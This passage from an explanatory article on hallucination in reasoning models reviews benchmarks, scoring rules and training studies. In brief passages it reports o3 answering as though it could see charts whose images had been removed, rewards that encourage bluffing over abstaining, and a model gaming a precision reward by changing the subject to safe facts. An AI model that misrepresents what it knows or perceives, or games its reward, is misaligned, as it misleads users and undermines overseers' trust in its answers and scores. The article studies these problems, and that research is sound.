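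Low recall on AbstentionBench doesn't necessarily mean a high hallucination rate, because the benchmark includes matters of opinion, where a firm answer may be overconfident without being false. PhantomBench (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appear in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. Any response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination.

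An R1-distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted an invented term 9% of the time when asked whether it existed, but explained it 67% of the time when asked what it meant. The model's hallucination rate averaged 45% across four kinds of question about invented terms. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reached 47% at its low reasoning setting. Most of the ordinary models in the same test did far better, with Llama 3.1 8B at 11% and Qwen3-8B at 5%.

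Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they did not compare matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest average hallucination rate on these questions, at 69%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, averaged 14%, though Jung and Gonen list it with the proprietary models rather than the reasoning models. The non-reasoning models with the best scores also tended to abstain more on questions about things that do exist, so some of their success comes from declining to answer more often overall.

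When gpt-oss-20b reasoned more, at its medium setting, its average hallucination rate fell from 47% to 29% on invented terms and from 51% to 42% on invented names of events, works and places. This is the reverse of what happened with s1.1 on unanswerable mathematics. However, gpt-oss-20b often ran out of space before answering at this setting, and the rates cover only the responses it finished. If it ran out more often on questions it would have got wrong, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

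### Newer reasoning models

Four months after o3, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained partly to hallucinate less. On SimpleQA without web access, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 40%. The faster gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, got 46% right and hallucinated on 47%. The reasoning model did better on both measures, but the two are separate models and may differ in other ways.

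Gpt-5-thinking's gains over o3 were modest on short questions and large elsewhere. In the same tests, o3 was right on 54% of questions and hallucinated on 46%. But on requests for long answers, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web browsing, using o3 as the fact-checker. On AbstentionBench, recall rose from 44% to 53%, so the newer model still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. The largest change came when OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive because the model answered as though it could see the chart, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's.

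By September 2026 reasoning models also led AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Fable's accuracy was 66% at the next-lower effort setting, so the extra reasoning barely improved accuracy. Comparing two high settings doesn't show how accurate Fable would be with reasoning switched off.

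Hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience can't be compared with those in OpenAI's system cards. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so its rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning. This is little evidence of how much the model knows, because any model that nearly always declines will score close to zero. The same formula applied to the PersonQA figures gives 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 86% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than o3, but its rate is higher because it almost never declined.

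Anthropic's recent models differ in how readily they decline to answer. On a multilingual test of obscure facts in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, according to a summary of Anthropic's results by hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Later that year, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI had earlier found that o3 also gave more correct and more incorrect answers than o1.

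## What explains the differences, and can training remove them?

Unlike V3, DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the training that taught it to do so also changed its weights. Either difference could cause the unsupported statements in its summaries.

### Does the reasoning itself cause hallucinations?

To look for an explanation, Vectara copied R1's chain of thought for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, the rate fell to 1.5%. On 831 articles, the first drop is about five summaries, which could easily be chance. The second is about 20, which is harder to attribute to chance.

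So a model can work from R1's chains of thought without necessarily repeating invented details in them. V3 can also reason in writing before it summarises without becoming less faithful. But V3 wrote the summaries and could leave out anything R1 had added, whereas R1 may use the same reasoning differently when it writes its own. The missing test is the reverse, in which R1 summarises without its reasoning. Vectara suggested that R1 is "overhelping" by adding details that seem relevant, perhaps because of how DeepSeek trained it, but said this was only a hypothesis.

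Newer models also show little effect from reasoning alone. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on a grid world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting, mainly because its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

Reasoning often helps a model answer from memory. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple template-based questions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. All three models did better with reasoning, even though most of the questions required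 no logical steps.

Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it answered 26.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The content of the reasoning helps too, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that there are 10–20% of facts that leading models can recall only if they think first.

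The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check them. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, a gap remained, but it seems to be much smaller. They didn't test the effect of inserting false facts, so this is a correlation. The result fits Zhang's suggestion that reasoning can both reduce and increase hallucination.

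### Rewards that favor guessing

Another possible cause is the way developers score answers. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses c points. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, answering would lose 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6), so the model should abstain.

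In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations start in initial training and survive later training because benchmarks reward guessing. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from patterns in other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after initial training. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so developers who optimise for them encourage guessing. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

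OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the point with the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two columns show what each model would score per 100 questions with no penalty for wrong answers and with a one-point penalty for each.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
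| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |

Compared with the newer model, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per hundred and got only two more right. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but deducting 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning training evidently doesn't force a model to guess this often. The comparison doesn't establish that different scoring produced the improvement, because OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it trained the newer model.

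The argument also applies to models without reasoning training. The paper's opening example is DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew. To explain why reasoning models might guess more, we must also assume that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds the same scoring into the training itself.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of such training. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Afterwards, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%.

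The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, mostly by removing or blurring necessary information. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. The same Qwen model refused to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on solvable school-level problems was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

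This is good evidence that the reward affects guessing, because Shi and colleagues measured the same models before and after training and then changed the mix of problems. It is less clear that the models learned the limits of their knowledge. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the questions in the factual test, but all of them were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located. A model that refused every factual question would do just as well, and the researchers didn't test the models on factual questions that have answers.

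Guessing also explains less about R1's summaries than about answers from memory, since the prompt contained the article.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that this allows false statements in the chain of thought to go uncorrected. They compared six pairs of models on three tests and found more hallucination in the reasoning models. In one test, HaluEval, the model has to pick the factual answer to a question from two candidates. V3 chose correctly 70.6% of the time and R1 51.8%. Li and Ng then examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to false reasoning steps. The next most common problem was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

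These results have several weaknesses. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled, so they had no reinforcement learning of their own. Random choice would score 50% on HaluEval, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 11.6%. Scores that far below chance suggest that many responses contained no usable answer, which is a different problem from choosing a false one. The 200 questions were all ones that only V3 got right, so they exclude every case in which reasoning corrected a mistake.

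Li and Ng also offer three theorems about why final-answer rewards would cause hallucination. One concerns the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the model. In their simplified setting, a correct answer produces a signal of size G and a wrong answer produces none. If the model is right with probability p, the average signal is pG and its variance is p(1 − p)G². This variance shrinks towards zero as p does, although Li and Ng call it extremely high when p is small. The noise does grow relative to the average signal, with a standard deviation equal to the average at p = 0.5 and about ten times the average at p = 0.01. This makes training on very hard problems erratic, but it doesn't by itself push the model towards inventing facts.

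According to another theorem, training can find the right answers only if it keeps the model's outputs varied, and Li and Ng argue that this variety makes hallucination more likely. But the theorem only gives a condition for success, and real training often makes outputs less varied. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning had this effect.

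The remaining theorem shows that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it always gives that answer, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. A model that always said "I don't know" would get stuck in the same way. The theorem helps explain why training might fail to remove a hallucination, but not why training would create one.

A chemistry study provides a more direct test because it follows one line of models through successive stages of training. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports that 34.7% of the claims in the original model's reasoning were fabricated. The rate fell to 22.1% after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed, at 22.6%, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. It fell to 4.3% when the reward also covered the claims in the reasoning.

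### Skipped training stages

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* links the accuracy losses of some reasoning models to training that left out either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To find out why, Yao and colleagues had a language model check three reasoning models' wrong answers for repetition of the same flawed line of thought and for answers that contradict the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with each fault, first on SimpleQA and then on TriviaQA.

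| Model | Training | Repeated flawed reasoning | Answer contradicted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6, 5.8 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8, 14.7 | 4.6, 4.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | Distillation only | 9.7, 17.9 | 1.0, 1.7 |

Repetition was more common in the two models that skipped a stage, but even in DeepMath-Zero the two faults together affected less than a quarter of the wrong answers. In one example, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating a made-up quotation from the television series *House of the Dragon* and never gave an answer. Size may matter too, since DeepMath-Zero has 7 billion parameters and the GLM model has 32 billion.

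Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the GLM model, which went through the full training. It rose for the three models that skipped a stage, from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for an R1-distilled Qwen2.5-14B. This fits the explanation, although only one model had the full training and its final error is close to that of the distilled Qwen2.5-14B.

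A further experiment adds little because its published scores appear to contain a copying error. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the probes do worse on models that skipped a training stage, but nine of the ten probe scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. One probe is listed at 15.5% on a model that answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, when predicting failure every time would have scored over 84%. Unless a later version corrects these figures, they are not independent evidence.

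R1 went through both stages, so its poor results in Li and Ng's tests seem to contradict this explanation. Hu and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled. However, Yao and colleagues asked models to recall facts, while HaluEval asks them to choose between two answers.

Controlled comparisons are scarce. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that a particular change improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable. Shi and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it measured refusals of unanswerable questions, not the accuracy of factual answers.

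### Rewarding accurate statements

If rewards that ignore false statements are part of the problem, rewards that penalize them should help. Li and Ng added a score for each sentence in the chain of thought: 1 if evidence from Wikipedia supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They checked the sentences with HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard. The method reinforces supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right.

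They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its share of truthful answers on another test, TruthfulQA, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. But the method also beat training on the same data with a reward for the final answer alone, on HaluEval and in mathematics, which suggests that feedback on the reasoning helps. The results don't confirm the three theorems, because rewarding true sentences should reduce false ones whatever caused them.

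Even a final-answer reward can help if the training questions are about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make models better at recalling what they know. Before that training, telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step improved its recall by about one percentage point, which suggests that it wasn't reasoning about facts as well as it could.

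Long answers are harder to reward, because there is no single right answer to check. Chen and colleagues used the automatic checker VeriScore to count the claims in a response (T) and the claims that web search supports (F). Their reward for a properly formatted response is:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term measures precision, the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. B is 1 if a language model judges the response better than the original model's and 0 if not, which discourages irrelevant answers. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

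Precision alone is easy to game, because a model can raise it by stating only a few safe facts or by changing the subject. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most accurate of its own sampled responses, then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over their six sets of open-ended questions. GPT-4o judged which answers were more helpful.

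| Reward | Hallucination rate | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 30.3% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.9% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model trained on precision and relevance, without the detail term, produced the main result: its hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points, and it made 23% more supported claims. Answers became more detailed even when precision was the only reward. The 1 added to the denominator of the precision score may have contributed, since a single true claim scores only 0.5 while 30 true claims out of 30 score 0.97. Relevance mattered more, because without that term GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers, although the hallucination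 rate was slightly lower.

The trained model scored 31.9%, well below the far larger V3's 45.0% on the same questions. It learned to be more accurate while its chains of thought also grew longer early in training. The size of the improvement is less certain, because VeriScore provided both the reward and the final test. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore with a different underlying model for each, but the trained model may still have learned to make the kinds of claims VeriScore tends to accept.
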